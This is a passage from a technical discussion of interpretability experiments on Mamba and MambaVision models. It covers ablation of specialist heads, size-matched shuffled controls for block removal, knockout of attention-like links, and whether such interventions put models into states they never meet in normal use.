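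They also set the input-dependent part of the step size Δ to zero in the specialist heads, which changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. Silencing the same heads raised it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats, so the signal that identified the heads explains little of their effect. But silencing is a much stronger intervention, because it removes everything a head outputs at every token, while the change to Δ leaves a learned constant that still produces a working step size. In Mamba-1, Jiang and Zhang set the whole step size to zero in the specialist channels, and the loss at the start of texts rose by 3.02 nats in the smallest model and 1.71 in the largest.

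The 2.7-billion-parameter model was also tested on retrieving a fact hidden in 1,024 tokens of text. It succeeded in all 30 trials when intact, in none when the specialists were silenced, and in all 30 when a random set was silenced. Retrieval also still worked under a stricter control, which silenced other heads with a strong step-size signal. In the largest Mamba-1 model, the corresponding control disrupted retrieval as much as silencing the specialists did, so the test could not distinguish the specialists' role from that of the control heads.

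What counts as a sink is also unsettled. Jiang and Zhang compared their specialists with the top 10% of units under each of four other measures. The overlap, as a share of all units in either set, was 0.07 to 0.15, against about 0.05 expected by chance. They did not test heavy columns in an implicit matrix, which would be another measure.

### Controls of the same size

The random sets in these experiments are matched for the number of heads, but not for the size of the change that silencing them makes. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* uses a stricter control. The researchers removed one block at a time, replacing its output with its average over 256 reference images. This is equivalent to adding a vector to the residual stream at each token. The control adds the same vector with its channels shuffled. If removal adds (2, −1), for example, the control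 might add (−1, 2). Both vectors have the same length and are added at the same place, but the shuffled one no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

The researchers ran both versions on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ten different shuffles per block. They included two transformers to check that the method can detect a difference where there is one. The last column below gives the part of the damage that depends on the block's content. It is 0 if the shuffled vectors do the same damage as the block for every block, and 1 if the gap between the shuffled vectors' damage and the block's damage is as large as the block's damage.

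| Model | Average accuracy loss per removed block (points) | Largest gap between removal and control (points) | Content share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MambaVision-T | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Swin-T | 1.66 | 1.25 | 0.24 |
| DeiT-Small | 2.10 | 8.75 | 0.91 |

In MambaVision-T, removing the first attention block of the third stage lowered performance by 1.13 points, more than removing any other block. The shuffled version lowered it by 1.29 points, so the block sits at a sensitive place in the network, where a meaningless change of the same size does as much harm. A standard analysis, without the shuffled comparison, would rank this block as the most important.

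Testing blocks one at a time also misses their combined effect. Removing all six Mamba blocks lowered the score by 3.90 points, and removing all six attention blocks lowered it by 20.58. Matching controls, which used the same shuffle for all blocks within a stage, lowered it by 1.80 and 7.81. Much of the damage from removing a group therefore depends on content, so a small effect from removing one component does not show that it is unimportant.

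The same control would work for knockout. Cutting a link subtracts a vector, with one number per channel, from the scan's output at the last token. The control would subtract a shuffled copy of that vector. The knockout experiments on factual prompts did not include this control, so the drop after cutting the subject could partly mean that the last position is easily disrupted in those layers. Cutting the first token in the same layers had a weak effect, which is evidence against this explanation, but the first token's terms may be smaller.

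The MambaVision experiments also show why the probability of the correct class can be misleading on its own. When the researchers froze Δ, B and C at average values in all Mamba blocks, accuracy fell by 1.1 points, but average confidence rose from 0.61 to 0.73 and the average probability of the correct class also rose. They therefore also recorded the correct class's rank among all classes, which does not change when a model only becomes more or less confident. Recording this rank in the knockout experiments would help explain the surge in Mamba-1.

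### States the model never meets

A common objection to removal experiments is that they put a model into states that never occur in normal use. Later layers may then react to the unusual input rather than to the missing information. The knockout paper acknowledges that its intervention is "not ecological" and that this alone could account for any change in probability.

The objection is stronger for Mamba's matrix than for softmax attention, because Mamba's weights constrain one another across rows and channels. In the three-token example, removing only entry (3, 1) leaves a matrix that no choice of Δ, B and C can produce. Larger states allow more patterns, but removing the same entry in hundreds or thousands of channels at once is still unlikely to leave matrices that the layer would compute.

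The knockout researchers reply that cutting the subject's links does damage mainly in the late-middle layers and in the slow channels, whereas a general disruption should do damage more widely. This argument is reasonable, but a network can be fragile in particular places, as MambaVision is.

Shuffled controls do not settle the matter alone, because they can be even stranger than removal. Shuffling may put a large value into a channel that normally holds small ones. In the first layer of DeiT-Small, the shuffled vector cost 10.1 points, against 1.4 for removal. The MambaVision researchers therefore ran two further checks on MambaVision-T:

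- They flipped the signs of randomly chosen channels, which keeps each channel's magnitude in place. The damage had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the damage from shuffling.
- They replaced a block's output with its output on another image, which is a state the block really produces. This ranked the blocks almost exactly as removal did, with a correlation of 0.96.

Replacing an output with another image's output did more harm than removing it. This was to be expected because the difference between two independent samples is typically about √2 times as large as one sample's distance from the average, so replacement makes a larger change at the same place. Replacement is therefore useful for checking the ranking of blocks but not for measuring how much of the damage depends on content.

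The average that replaces an output must also come from suitable data. When the researchers ran MambaVision-T on larger images but reused averages from the original size, removal and control did the same damage. With averages from the larger images, removal did 0.23 points more damage than the control, an effect the mismatch had hidden.

They also checked that freezing the selection parameters can reveal when a model relies on selection. They gave a 130-million-parameter Mamba random token sequences that repeat once, so that only copying can predict the second half. The intact model copied 19% of the tokens correctly, and freezing either B or C reduced this to zero. If freezing has no effect in another model, the method is therefore less likely to be at fault.

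For factual prompts, a less artificial version of knockout would replace the subject's term instead of deleting it. Researchers could run two prompts with the same relation and different subjects, then insert the first subject's term into the second run. If the answer changed to the first subject's attribute, general damage would be an unlikely explanation, because it would not tend to produce that particular word. The phonebook experiment used this logic when it exchanged step sizes between matched prompts. However, even a successful exchange may not identify the route the model usually takes. The MambaVision paper cites earlier work on language models in which inserting activations changed behaviour by activating a pathway that is dormant in normal use.
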